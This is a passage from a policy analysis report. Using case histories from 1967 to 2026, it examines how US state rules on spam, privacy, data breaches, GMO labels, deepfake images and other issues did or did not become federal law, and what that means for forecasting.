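| Do-not-call lists | Opposed, then sued | Consumers; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC's revision of its telemarketing rule | That rule | Floor; copied |
| Spam email | Lobbied for a federal law | Email marketers | California law due on 1 January 2004 | Its own bill | Ceiling; weaker than California's law |
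| Genetic discrimination | Insurers and employers opposed | Patients and geneticists | New House majority in 2007 | Its own bill | Floor; copied |
| Plastic microbeads | Supported | Great Lakes lawmakers | A run of differing state bans in 2015 | Amendment to the federal cosmetics statute | Ceiling; as strict as the strictest states |
| Food labels | Wanted to block state labels, then compromised | Food companies | Vermont law due on 1 July 2016 | A marine-research bill | Ceiling; weaker than Vermont's law |
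| Free credit freezes | Lost fees, gained one national rule | Consumer groups | Equifax data breach of 2017 | A banking bill | Ceiling; free, but narrower than some state laws |
| Intimate images | Supported | Victims and their families; the First Lady | Individual cases; White House support | Its own bill | Floor; copied and extended |

### Car exhaust, 1967

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government started work on standards, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress authorised federal standards for new cars in 1965. The Air Quality Act of 1967 then barred states from setting their own, but let California apply for a waiver, as the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains.

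The growth in state rules that Elliott, Ackerman and Millian described had mostly not yet happened for car exhaust. The National Academies note that no state except California had adopted final standards by 30 March 1966. Carmakers wanted protection from rules that other states might adopt, and the 1967 act provided it. A Senate report argued that the industry could keep its costs down because it faced "only one potential variation".

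Congress adopted California's idea and left the state free to go further. Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, said the state could "act as a testing agent" for the rest of the country. The law therefore limited how far the other 49 states could go, but California could still produce the next rule for the federal government to copy.

### Telemarketing calls, 2003

In the 1990s, the FTC's telemarketing rule only stopped a company from calling people who had told that company not to call. A single national registry later let people refuse calls from telemarketers in general (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

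States created do-not-call lists before the federal government did. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Ring In Do-Not-Call Laws* (2001) counted 24 states that were creating such lists or stopping telemarketers from blocking caller ID, and seven had passed do-not-call laws in the previous six months. The seven included Republican-run Wyoming, and Democratic-run North Carolina had acted the year before. Wisconsin's consumer offices received more than 1,000 requests to join a list before the state had one. Pew calls Florida's 1998 law the first, but *State Do Not Call Lists*, a reference table from the software company Genesys, dates Alaska's list to 1996.

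Marketers told Pew that do-not-call laws were unnecessary, but in January 2003 the FTC created a national do-not-call registry by revising its own rule, according to a Florida Senate report. Telemarketers sued, arguing among other things that Congress had never given the agency this power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Telemarketing Regulation*. That September a federal judge agreed that the FTC lacked the power, and within days Congress passed a law confirming that the agency had it.

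This is the only one of the eight cases in which an agency acted before Congress did, so a forecaster who followed only bills would have noticed the rule very late. The federal government copied the states' central list but let states keep their own lists, and about a dozen still do.

### Spam, 2003

Spam made up roughly 40% of American email in 2003, according to the California legislature's findings in FindLaw's *California’s New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. Congress had been debating the problem for six years, according to Mondaq's *The Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, and had failed to pass dozens of bills. Meanwhile, more than 35 states had enacted their own laws, according to Dorsey's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004).

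Most of those laws allowed unsolicited advertising but banned particular kinds of deception and required disclosures. California's 1998 law, for example, made senders offer a way to opt out and put "ADV:" in the subject line. Companies could tolerate rules like these, and for years Congress felt little pressure to replace them.

California then passed a much stricter law, SB 186, in September 2003. It replaced opt-out with opt-in, so a company could not send marketing email to a Californian who had neither consented nor done business with it before. The law covered email sent to or from California. It also imposed strict liability (Holland & Knight, 2003), so a sender could be liable without intending to break the law. It was to take effect on 1 January 2004.

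An email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so marketers could not easily follow one rule in California and another in Ohio. California's opt-in law, SB 186, therefore threatened to become the national rule in practice. One strict state was enough to make the industry want a federal law, but the state also has to matter commercially. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Anti-Spam Legislation* (2003) reports that Delaware had an opt-in law too, but that law seems to have caused no comparable alarm.

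Archie's *Spam Gets Canned* (2003) recounts that marketers "aggressively lobbied" Congress to act before January. The Senate passed its bill by 97 votes to 0 in October, and President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December. The act took effect on the day SB 186 would have.

Sources differ on how much of this to credit to California. Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004) describes SB 186 as having forced the industry to go to Congress. In Archie's milder account, marketers asked Congress to "accelerate" final passage, which implies that a bill was already moving. The state deadline explains why the act passed in December 2003, but it is weaker evidence that Congress would otherwise have passed nothing.

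The federal act is an opt-out law, so a company may email anyone until that person asks it to stop. The act also increases penalties for harvesting addresses from websites and for "dictionary attacks", in which a spammer emails large numbers of guessed addresses. It preempts state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except for their bans on falsity and deception. General state laws on trespass, contract and fraud still apply, as the Congressional Research Service (2004) points out. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* identifies preemption as the reason the industry supported the act so strongly. Appelman (2004), in *CAN-SPAM*, called the result a "toothless tiger".

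Congress adopted the main duties of the ordinary state laws against deceptive and unwanted email, which required senders to be honest and to let recipients opt out. It did not adopt the main duty in California's SB 186, which required senders to get consent first. Congress replaced that duty with a weaker one and barred California from enforcing its own. SB 186 therefore counts as a failure under the definition of scaling up used here, even though it did more than any other state law to bring about the federal act. A forecaster who gave a high probability to "a federal spam law" in October 2003 would have been right, but the same forecast for "a federal opt-in rule" would have been badly wrong.

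### Genetic discrimination, 2008

People feared that insurers would use genetic test results to refuse them cover or charge them more. Wisconsin banned such discrimination in the early 1990s. Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced the first version of a federal ban in December 1995, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*. By then, researchers had identified more than 6,000 single-gene disorders, Slaughter (2013) recalls in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*.

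The American Society of Human Genetics' *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* recounts that the bill took 13 years to pass and that patient groups and scientific societies campaigned for it throughout. More than 40 states came to restrict health insurers' use of genetic information, and more than 30 restricted employers' use. Insurers and business groups opposed a federal law. They had no strict state deadline to avoid and no reason to prefer a single national rule to the existing rules.

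Few members of Congress opposed the bill in public. The Senate passed versions of it unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but Republican leaders in the House never brought either to a vote. After Democrats won the House in the 2006 elections, Slaughter became chair of the committee that decides which bills reach the floor, and the House passed the bill in 2007 by 420 votes to 3. That margin suggests that a majority had existed for years and would have passed the bill earlier if leaders had scheduled a vote. President Bush signed it on 21 May 2008. The law covers health insurance and employment, and leaves stricter state laws in place.

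### Plastic microbeads, 2015

Microbeads are tiny plastic particles that manufacturers put in face scrubs and toothpaste and that wash down drains into lakes. Illinois banned them in 2014, apparently the only state to do so that year. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *Microbeads* listed eight states with bans, including Democratic-run Connecticut and Republican-run Indiana and Wisconsin. Beveridge & Diamond's *Nationwide Ban on Plastic Microbeads in Cosmetics* lists seven, including California and New Jersey, neither of which is on the first list. Together the lists include ten states.

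The bans differed in their dates and definitions. In November 2015, a House committee rewrote the federal bill to preempt state and local laws and add phase-out dates that the industry considered feasible, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The industry's trade association then praised the bill, and Congress passed it within weeks.

The federal microbead ban was in some ways stricter than the state laws it preempted. The Rose Sheet's *House Microbeads Bill Advances With State Preemption Recommendation* notes that the federal text also bars biodegradable plastic beads, which some state laws allowed. White (2015), in *National Microbead Ban Moves Forward in the House*, reports that the federal ban ended manufacture in July 2017 and sale in July 2018, with an extra year for non-prescription drugs. California's ban on sales was not due to start until 2020.

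Companies accepted the federal microbead ban because they had other ingredients to use, and because one national date was cheaper to meet than ten separate ones. Strifling asks in *The Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015* whether the act is a model for environmental law or a "black swan", and points to its narrow scope and broad support. The law passed so quickly that counting states would have given forecasters little warning. Only one state had a ban at the end of 2014, a year before the president signed the federal one.

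### Labels on genetically modified food, 2016

Three states passed laws requiring labels on food made with genetically modified ingredients. Connecticut went first in 2013 and Maine followed, but neither law would take effect until neighbouring states had passed one as well, according to JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond*. Neither state was willing to burden its own shops and suppliers alone. Vermont's Act 120, passed in 2014, had no such condition and was set to take effect on 1 July 2016.

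Vermont's rule covered only about 0.2% of the US population, but food companies distribute nationally, and keeping separate packages for one small state is expensive. Fourteen other states had similar bills pending, so Vermont's rule might soon have been one of several.

The companies first challenged the law in court. Trade groups argued that it violated their freedom of speech and interfered with interstate commerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws* describes. A judge declined to suspend the law, and an appeal was still pending in June 2016, according to McGuireWoods.

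They also went to Congress, mainly to block state laws rather than to get a national rule. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have preempted state labelling laws and made labels voluntary, according to Arnold & Porter's *Senate Passes Bipartisan GMO Labeling Bill* (2016). Daloz (2015), of the Vermont attorney general's office, had testified a month earlier that the nation adopts policies developed by states once they have had time to mature, and Vermont was asking for that time. In March 2016 a similar voluntary bill failed in the Senate, where it needed Democratic votes.

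Some companies began to comply, and Vermont's law produced a "California effect" even though the state has fewer people than many cities. *Senate Introduces Bill to Overturn Vermont's Mandatory GMO Labeling Law*, a blog post from that summer, describes GMO labels appearing on packages across the country.

A week before Vermont's labeling law took effect, Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, agreed on a mandatory federal standard for disclosing genetically engineered food, which companies could meet with text, a symbol or a digital link (Hahn, Colas and Barcham, *Congress Passes Mandatory GE Disclosure Legislation to Preempt Vermont Act 120*, 2016). The Senate passed it on 7 July by 63 votes to 30 (Morgan Lewis, *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law*, 2016), and the House followed a week later by 306 to 117 (Faegre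 Drinker, *Congress Passes GE Labeling Bill*, 2016). President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

The Senate put the text of the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) into an unrelated bill to reauthorise the National Sea Grant College Program, which funds marine research. It had also put the Affordable Care Act into an unrelated bill. The 2016 law's official title still refers to the Sea Grant reauthorisation. A model that judged the bill by its original title and sponsors would have forecast the prospects of that reauthorisation rather than those of the food-labelling standard.

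Congress weakened Vermont's GMO labelling rule. Act 120 required plain words on the package, while the federal act lets companies print a code that shoppers must scan instead. It also bars states from keeping requirements that differ from the federal one (Keller and Heckman, *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law*). The Agriculture Department had two years to write the details, and compliance became mandatory only in 2022. Vermont's senators, Patrick Leahy and Bernie Sanders, opposed the bill. So did labelling campaigners, who objected in GMWatch's *Will US Senate vote nullify Vermont's historic GMO labelling law?* (2016) that its definition would leave out many products.

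Still, the federal law has the same target as Vermont's and its main duty is disclosure, so it counts as scaling up, though only just. A forecaster in July 2015 would have thought the most likely federal outcome was a block on state rules with nothing to replace them. Companies got the block together with a mandatory federal rule because the Senate would not pass the block alone and Vermont's deadline left no time to hold out for it.

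### Free credit freezes, 2018

A credit freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's credit file, which makes it hard for a thief to open an account in that person's name. California required credit bureaus to offer freezes in 2001, and nearly every state followed over the next dozen years. Most states let the bureaus charge a fee, which EPIC's *New Federal Law Makes Credit Freezes Free for All Consumers* (2018) puts at $2 to $10 to place or lift a freeze.

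In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach of the personal data of more than 140 million people. Some states responded by abolishing the fees for freezing a credit file, including Washington, whose legislature acted early in 2018. Congress abolished the fees nationwide that May, in a few pages of a much larger law that loosened rules on banks. The law also lets parents freeze the files of children under 16, according to the FTC's *Starting Today, New Law Allows Consumers to Place Free Credit Freezes* (2018).

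Consumer groups had asked for free credit freezes but disliked the federal law that provided them. Grant (2018), in *Giving With One Hand, Taking Away With the Other*, objected that the law would weaken some existing state rights and stop states from adding stronger ones. WashPIRG, a consumer group in Washington State, warned that it left people more exposed to insurance fraud because the federal freeze does not apply to checks by insurers. The credit bureaus, which Krebs on Security notes earn money by selling copies of people's files, could no longer charge for freezes but now had a single national rule to follow.

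Congress copied the most generous states on price, but its law covered less than some states' laws did. It acted when it did because of a data breach and the banks' own push for legislation. The states had already tested a rule that a committee could add to the bill.

### Intimate images, 2025

The TAKE IT DOWN Act drew on two sets of state laws, one of which bans publishing real intimate images without consent. New Jersey passed the first such law in 2004, but most states acted only after a campaign began about ten years later. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, drafted the first model statute and worked with the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an advocacy group. Franks and a co-author noted that New York joined 42 other states and Washington, D.C., when it passed its law in 2019. In May 2025, South Carolina became the last state to pass one, according to the law firm C.A. Goldberg.

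Laws that covered AI-made images spread quickly after Virginia's. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who sponsored the federal bill, cited 20 states with such laws when he introduced it in June 2024, 29 when a committee approved it in July, and 30 when the Senate passed it in February 2025. Nine states are very unlikely to have passed laws in six weeks of summer, so the June figure was probably too low by almost a third.

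The bill began with a Texas high-school student who found faked nude pictures of herself on Snapchat. Getting them removed took months, dozens of requests and a call from Senator Ted Cruz, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan group of senators targets deepfake revenge porn with new legislation*. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the bill so that other victims could get such pictures removed without a senator's help.

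House members also described cases from their home states. In the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025), Gus Bilirakis of Florida describes a teacher who turned yearbook photos into explicit images of students. Police could not fully charge the teacher because the law covered only real pictures.

The bill failed once before it passed:

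1. In 2024 the Senate passed it unanimously. Congressional leaders put it into the year-end spending package and then took it out again, and it expired with that Congress.
2. In January 2025 its sponsors reintroduced it, and the Senate passed it unanimously again in February.
3. In April a House committee approved it by 49 votes to 1. Its Democrats complained in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025) that Republicans would accept no amendments, because they wanted exactly the text that the Senate had passed.
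4. On 28 April the House passed that text, and the bill became law in May.

The Take It Down Act first failed as part of a must-pass bill, which is usually the safer route, and later became law on its own. Between the two attempts, Melania Trump met with victims and President Trump endorsed the bill in a speech to Congress. The House then refused amendments, so the bill never had to go back to the Senate. No state law was about to take effect at the time.

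It also faced almost no opposition. An organiser at Public Citizen told CNN that sexual deepfakes were "such a clear harm with no benefit". The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* quotes two letters of support, one signed by more than 185 organisations and survivors and the other by Meta, Amazon, Google and X.

The companies' support differs from that of the marketers and food producers, who wanted to escape a state law. Few states required platforms to do anything about these images, and the only state removal duty described in Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) allowed 30 days. The federal deadline is far shorter and state laws still apply, so the act adds to the platforms' burden. It also protects them from lawsuits over content they remove in good faith. The companies may have supported the bill for that protection, or because none wanted to be seen opposing it. *A Takedown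 of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the industry's support "shortsighted".

Congress copied the main features of the act's criminal half from the states. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult if the image is fake and the person did not consent, or if it is real and the person could reasonably expect it to stay private. The publication must also be meant to cause harm or actually cause it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. State laws with similar limits had survived free-speech challenges in the highest courts of six states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of the eight cases, this is the clearest example of Congress benefiting from state experience, although it could learn from the courts only whether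 the rule was lawful and not whether it reduced abuse.

The removal duty was largely new, and it drew most of the criticism. The FTC enforces it against websites and apps that host users' content, but not against email services or internet providers. Unlike copyright law, the act has no step for users to contest a removal. NAAG, the attorneys general's association, reports that this omission drew objections from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the group behind the original state campaign.

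The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites, as Newsroom America reported. Because the act sets only minimum requirements, states have continued to legislate. Minnesota has banned "nudification" tools, which make nude images from ordinary photos, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block that law. Masnick (2026), a critic of such tools, thinks the ban is unconstitutionally broad.

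Agreement on the harm did not lead Congress to enact every proposed remedy. A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of AI-made images sue in federal court, as New York already lets them do in its own courts. The Senate passed it in July 2024, months before first passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By August 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act was law, but NAAG described the DEFIANCE Act as still stalled in the House.

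## US technology rules that Congress left to the states

Many state technology rules looked as promising as the eight that became federal law, but Congress did not adopt them. The tables below give the same facts for eight of these rules. Members of Congress introduced a bill on each, and in five cases at least one chamber passed one. The tables leave out state rules that no member of Congress took up. This makes the comparison a hard test for the indicators, because it is harder to distinguish rules that passed from rules that nearly passed than to identify rules that had no chance.

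| Rule | First state | States with the rule | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach notices | California, 2002 | All 50 by 2018 | Both parties |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | 24 by June 2026 | Both parties |
| Biometric privacy | Illinois, 2008 | 3 with a separate law | Both parties |
| Driverless cars | Nevada, 2011 | More than 30 | Both parties |
| Net neutrality | Washington, 2018 | About 6 | Democrats, with one divided |
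| Right to repair | Massachusetts, 2012 (cars) | At least 9 by 2025 | Mostly Democrats, plus Texas |
| Online sales tax | New York, 2008 | About 20 before 2018, now all 45 with a state sales tax | Both parties |
| Children's design rules | California, 2022 | At least 6 | Both parties |

| Rule | Industry | Closest federal bill | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach notices | Wanted one national rule | Passed the House, 2009 | Preemption, and when a company must give notice |
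| Consumer privacy | Wanted one national rule | Passed a House committee 53–2, 2022 | Preemption and the right to sue |
| Biometric privacy | Opposed | Senate bill, 2020, no committee vote | No Republican sponsor |
| Driverless cars | Wanted a federal law | Passed the House, 2017 | Senate Democrats' objections on safety and the right to sue |
| Net neutrality | Broadband providers opposed, many websites in favour | Passed the House, 2019 | Republican Senate leaders refused a vote |
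| Right to repair | Most manufacturers opposed | Car repair bill, passed a House subcommittee, 2023 | No vote in the full committee |
| Online sales tax | Split | Passed the Senate 69–27, 2013 | House leaders refused a vote |
| Children's design rules | Split | Passed the Senate 91–3, 2024; a rival bill passed the House, 2026 | The chambers disagree on the main duty |

None of the eight was a federal statute at the start of 2026. Congress worked on at least three of them during the year: consumer privacy, driverless cars and children's design rules.

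### Data breach notices

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal data. No other state followed for two years. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as small businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people it was legally required to tell. Attorneys general in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the company wrote to about 110,000 more people. More than 20 states passed breach laws that year. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to pass them, in 2018.

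Congress also started work on a national law in 2005, but several committees claimed jurisdiction and each wrote its own bill. The House passed one by voice vote in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The House tried again after thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in 2013, and a House committee approved a new bill in 2015 by 29 votes to 20.

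The 2015 bill would have required notice of a data breach only where there was a reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm, whereas California requires it when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted data. The bill would also have displaced the state laws. Companies liked both features, but forty-seven attorneys general wrote to Congress that July to oppose preemption, and the bill never reached the floor.

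Congress did require breach notices for health records. It put the requirement in the economic stimulus act of 2009, a must-pass bill, and added it to existing federal health-privacy rules that let states be stricter. This gave the requirement a way through Congress without a fight over preempting state laws, but it covered only one kind of data.

Diffusion models leave out Congress, so a forecaster using one to predict a general federal breach law would have had to improvise. The simplest way is to treat Congress as one more government without the law and assume it adopts at the states' current rate. About 23 states had a breach law at the end of 2005 and about 35 a year later, so 12 of the 27 remaining states, or 44%, adopted one in 2006. At that rate, the two-year Congress beginning in January 2007 would have had a 69% chance (1 − 0.56²) of passing one. The forecaster would have had no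 reason to lower that estimate because of party, since both Republican and Democratic states were adopting these laws.

Neither that Congress nor the next eight passed a general data breach law. A 69% forecast that the first of these Congresses would pass one has a Brier score of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

The forecast fails because each new state law left Congress with less to do. By 2017 only Alabama and South Dakota lacked a breach law, and they had under 2% of the population. A federal law that kept stricter state rules would have protected hardly anyone new, and one that replaced them would mainly have saved companies money while weakening protection for people in stricter states. Shipan and Volden described this effect as a pressure valve. The savings would also have been modest, because a company pays for notices only after a breach and can usually notify everyone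 on the strictest state's schedule. States have kept tightening their rules without Congress. California began enforcing a 30-day deadline in January 2026.

### Consumer privacy: a federal rule that industry wanted

General privacy laws give people rights over the data that companies hold about them, typically to see it, correct it, delete it and refuse its sale. California passed the first in 2018, and 20 states had one by the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025). Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont brought the total to 24 by June 2026, according to American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). Republicans run the first three states, and Vermont's government is divided. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes the new laws as largely following a framework that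 most states now share.

State privacy laws seemed more likely than most state rules to become national law. Both parties had adopted them, companies were asking for a national version, and federal bills could copy the existing text. The bills failed because of disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption) and whether people should be able to sue companies that break the federal law (a "private right of action"). Most companies and Republicans want preemption without private lawsuits, while most Democrats and privacy groups want private lawsuits and will accept preemption only if the federal rule is stronger than existing state laws.

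| Bill | State laws | Right to sue | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), 2022 | Displaced, with exceptions | Limited | Passed a House committee 53–2 |
| American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), 2024 | Displaced, with exceptions | Limited | House committee cancelled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Displaced almost entirely | None | House subcommittee hearing |

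The first of these bills, ADPPA, shows that a bargain was possible. It would have let people sue for actual damages and for court orders to stop a violation, and it would have let Illinois keep its biometric law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, disliked the preemption clauses in ADPPA and APRA but backed both bills, according to its deputy director in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026). But Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, declined to schedule ADPPA for a vote, saying it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Cantwell then co-wrote APRA, but House Republican leaders objected to it.

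The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, abandons the bargain. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) notes that the bill mostly follows the framework that most states with privacy laws enacted. Its preemption clause covers state laws "relating to" its subject, the broadest wording available, and regulators would have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before acting. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* defends the design because it would give businesses one predictable standard, enforced by expert agencies. Democrats at the June hearing called the standard "weaker than the weakest state law", according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026).

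That description is harsh but has some basis. Fitzgerald counts 12 states, with 80 million residents, that make companies honour a browser setting that refuses data sales on every site at once. The bill would instead give the Commerce Department three years to report on whether such a setting is feasible. Nineteen of the 22 state laws in Fitzgerald's count require companies to assess the risks of their data processing, but the bill does not. If Congress passed it, the common state model would still count as scaled up, since the rights to see, correct and delete data would become federal law. Maryland's much stricter limit on what companies may collect would not count as scaled up. Maryland took that limit from the text of ADPPA, a federal bill that failed.

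Each strong state law makes the deadlock worse, because it gives companies another reason to want preemption and gives the law's defenders more to lose. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told StateScoop that industry asks why it should support a federal standard that leaves laws like Illinois's in place. Democrats defended those same laws at the hearing.

By late August the bill was still in committee, and *US HB8413* (LegiScan, 2026) listed only Republican sponsors. Experts interviewed for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) cited the midterm elections and other business in Congress as obstacles.

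The improvised forecast, which treats Congress as the next state, does badly here too. Seven of the 37 states without a privacy law passed one in 2024, or 19%. Applying that rate to Congress in January 2025 gives a 34% chance of a federal law by January 2027, and a base rate of about 3% would have been far more accurate. The ordinary diffusion baseline did well for the states. At DellaVigna and Kim's average of 5% a year, about three of the remaining 30 states would have passed a privacy law in 2025 and 2026, and four did.

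The state count is misleading partly because the states did not adopt the laws independently. Fitzgerald traces many of the laws to a draft by large technology companies. The draft failed in Washington State in 2019 and became law in Virginia in 2021, after a lobbyist took a similar bill to a legislator there. Fitzgerald also told the subcommittee that the companies spread the model so they could present it to Congress as a consensus. This is an opponent's account of their motive. Still, if one campaign produced most of the laws, the twenty adoptions are better evidence of the campaign's reach than of twenty legislatures' separate judgments.

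The other reason, which also applies to breach notices, is that a state legislature never has to decide whether to cancel other states' laws. Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Connecticut could both vote for privacy rights without addressing that question, which divides their parties in Washington, so no number of bipartisan state votes could show how Congress would settle it.

### Children's design rules: the case most likely to change

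Design rules require online services to build in protections for children, such as private default settings or limits on features that encourage compulsive use. California passed the first in 2022, and a federal judge blocked it a year later on free-speech grounds. Maryland, Vermont and Republican-run Nebraska passed their own versions, and MultiState (2026) reports new design requirements in Connecticut and Arkansas.

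Earlier federal bills on children's online safety cleared the Senate and a House committee but never reached the president, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Both chambers acted in 2026. In March, a House committee approved the KIDS Act on a party-line vote, with a clause that would have preempted stricter state laws. The Record describes that clause as a major obstacle. In June, the committee's Republican chair and leading Democrat agreed to let states pass stricter laws, and the House passed the bill within days by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill gained support from both parties after this change, but the compromise also added privacy protections for minors, so preemption may not explain the whole shift.

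Another dispute remains over what platforms must do to prevent harm. The House bill requires them to have "reasonable policies" against listed harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a "duty of care", a broader legal obligation to prevent harms that include eating disorders and depression. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), who wrote the Senate bill, called the House text "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*. Free-speech groups object to both approaches.

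The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill by voice vote in August (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the two chambers still had to reconcile their bills. The Record wrote before the midterms that the bill might advance in the session between November and January. If either text becomes law, this case moves to the other list, probably as a floor.

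The KIDS Act could also make a state privacy measure national law while the general privacy bill stays in committee. The June compromise would create a federal registry of data brokers, a measure that Vermont enacted in 2018 and several states have copied.

### The other five

Driverless-car legislation had the strongest start in Congress. After Nevada legalised testing in 2011, more than 30 states, both Republican and Democratic, adopted laws or similar rules, and carmakers wanted Congress to bar states from setting their own performance standards for the vehicles. In 2017 the House passed such a bill by voice vote, and a Senate committee approved another without dissent. A few Democratic senators then held up the Senate bill because they wanted stronger safety rules and a guarantee that passengers could take injury claims to court instead of private arbitration. Supporters tried and failed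 to attach it to larger bills in 2018. A House subcommittee approved a new version in February 2026.

Only Illinois, Texas and Washington have separate laws on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, and only the Illinois law lets individuals sue. That right has made it the most feared of the three and a persistent obstacle in federal privacy talks. Two senators on the left introduced a standalone federal biometric bill in 2020, but it got no committee vote. Several states now regulate biometric data within their general privacy laws instead. Louisiana's new law, for instance, requires a specific notice when a business sells biometric data, according to Venable.

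Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging websites for faster delivery. States took up the subject in 2018 because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had just repealed its own rules, so the policy was federal before it was state law. Democrats ran nearly all the states that passed laws. In 2019 the Democratic-controlled House passed a bill to restore the federal rules, but the Republican Senate leader said it was dead on arrival.

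Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent repairers. Massachusetts passed the first such law for cars in 2012. New York passed the first for electronics in 2022, and Texas followed in 2025. A federal bill on car repair passed a House subcommittee in 2023 but went no further. In 2025 both chambers put a right to repair military equipment into their versions of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final text.

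Online sales tax is the only one of the eight issues on which the states got what they wanted from a court. A 1992 Supreme Court decision barred states from making sellers collect sales tax unless they had a physical presence in the state. In 2008, New York tried to get around this by treating a seller as present if local websites earned commissions for sending it customers. Physical stores wanted Congress to lift the restriction, eBay opposed the change, and Amazon moved from opposition to support. The Senate passed a bill in 2013, but House Republicans regarded it as a tax increase. Karch and Rosenthal found that state influence on this issue faded in the later stages of lawmaking.

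### How a state rule reaches the whole country without Congress

In 2016 South Dakota stopped waiting for Congress and passed a sales-tax law that openly conflicted with the 1992 decision, so that the Supreme Court could reconsider it. The law included its own fast route through the courts. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court upheld the state's approach by five votes to four. The law covered sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state, and other states copied it, often with the same thresholds. By 2023 every state with a general sales tax had such a law. The Court imposed no national duty, so the rule doesn't count as scaled up, but the effect on online sellers is nearly the same.

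Settlements can also spread one state's rule. Clearview AI, which sells face-recognition searches of internet photos, settled an Illinois case in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide. Facebook paid $650 million to settle another Illinois case and later shut down its face-recognition system worldwide, though it also cited wider public concern.

Federal agencies can act faster than Congress, but their rules are less likely to last. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the agency had no power to impose them. When a court made a similar ruling about the do-not-call registry, Congress granted the authority within days. It did not do so for net neutrality, on which the parties disagreed, and the state laws remained. Narrower agency requirements have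 been more stable. The federal road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and public companies have had to disclose serious cyberattacks to investors since 2023.

Companies sometimes extend a state rule nationwide themselves, which is known as the California effect. Microsoft offered the main rights in California's privacy law to customers throughout the United States. In 2021, AT&T stopped letting websites pay to exempt their traffic from customers' data allowances. It ended the practice nationwide because California's net neutrality law banned it and the company could not separate Californian traffic.

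The carmakers went further in January 2014 and signed a contract to give independent repairers in every state the information that the Massachusetts law required. In return, the repairers' trade groups agreed to stop seeking similar laws elsewhere. The rule therefore gained national reach but lost its main advocates for legislation. Wayfair similarly gave state officials less reason to lobby Congress, because they no longer needed its permission to collect the tax. A forecaster should therefore lower the estimated chance of a federal statute when a rule reaches the whole country by another route, even though its supporters have won.

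## Which indicators separated the two groups of cases

The sixteen histories allow a direct check of the eight indicators. An indicator that helps to predict federal law should have been more common among the eight rules that became law than among the eight that did not. The World Resources Institute's *Climate Policy in the State Laboratory* is the closest earlier attempt at such a check, and examines what state climate programmes would need to influence federal policy.

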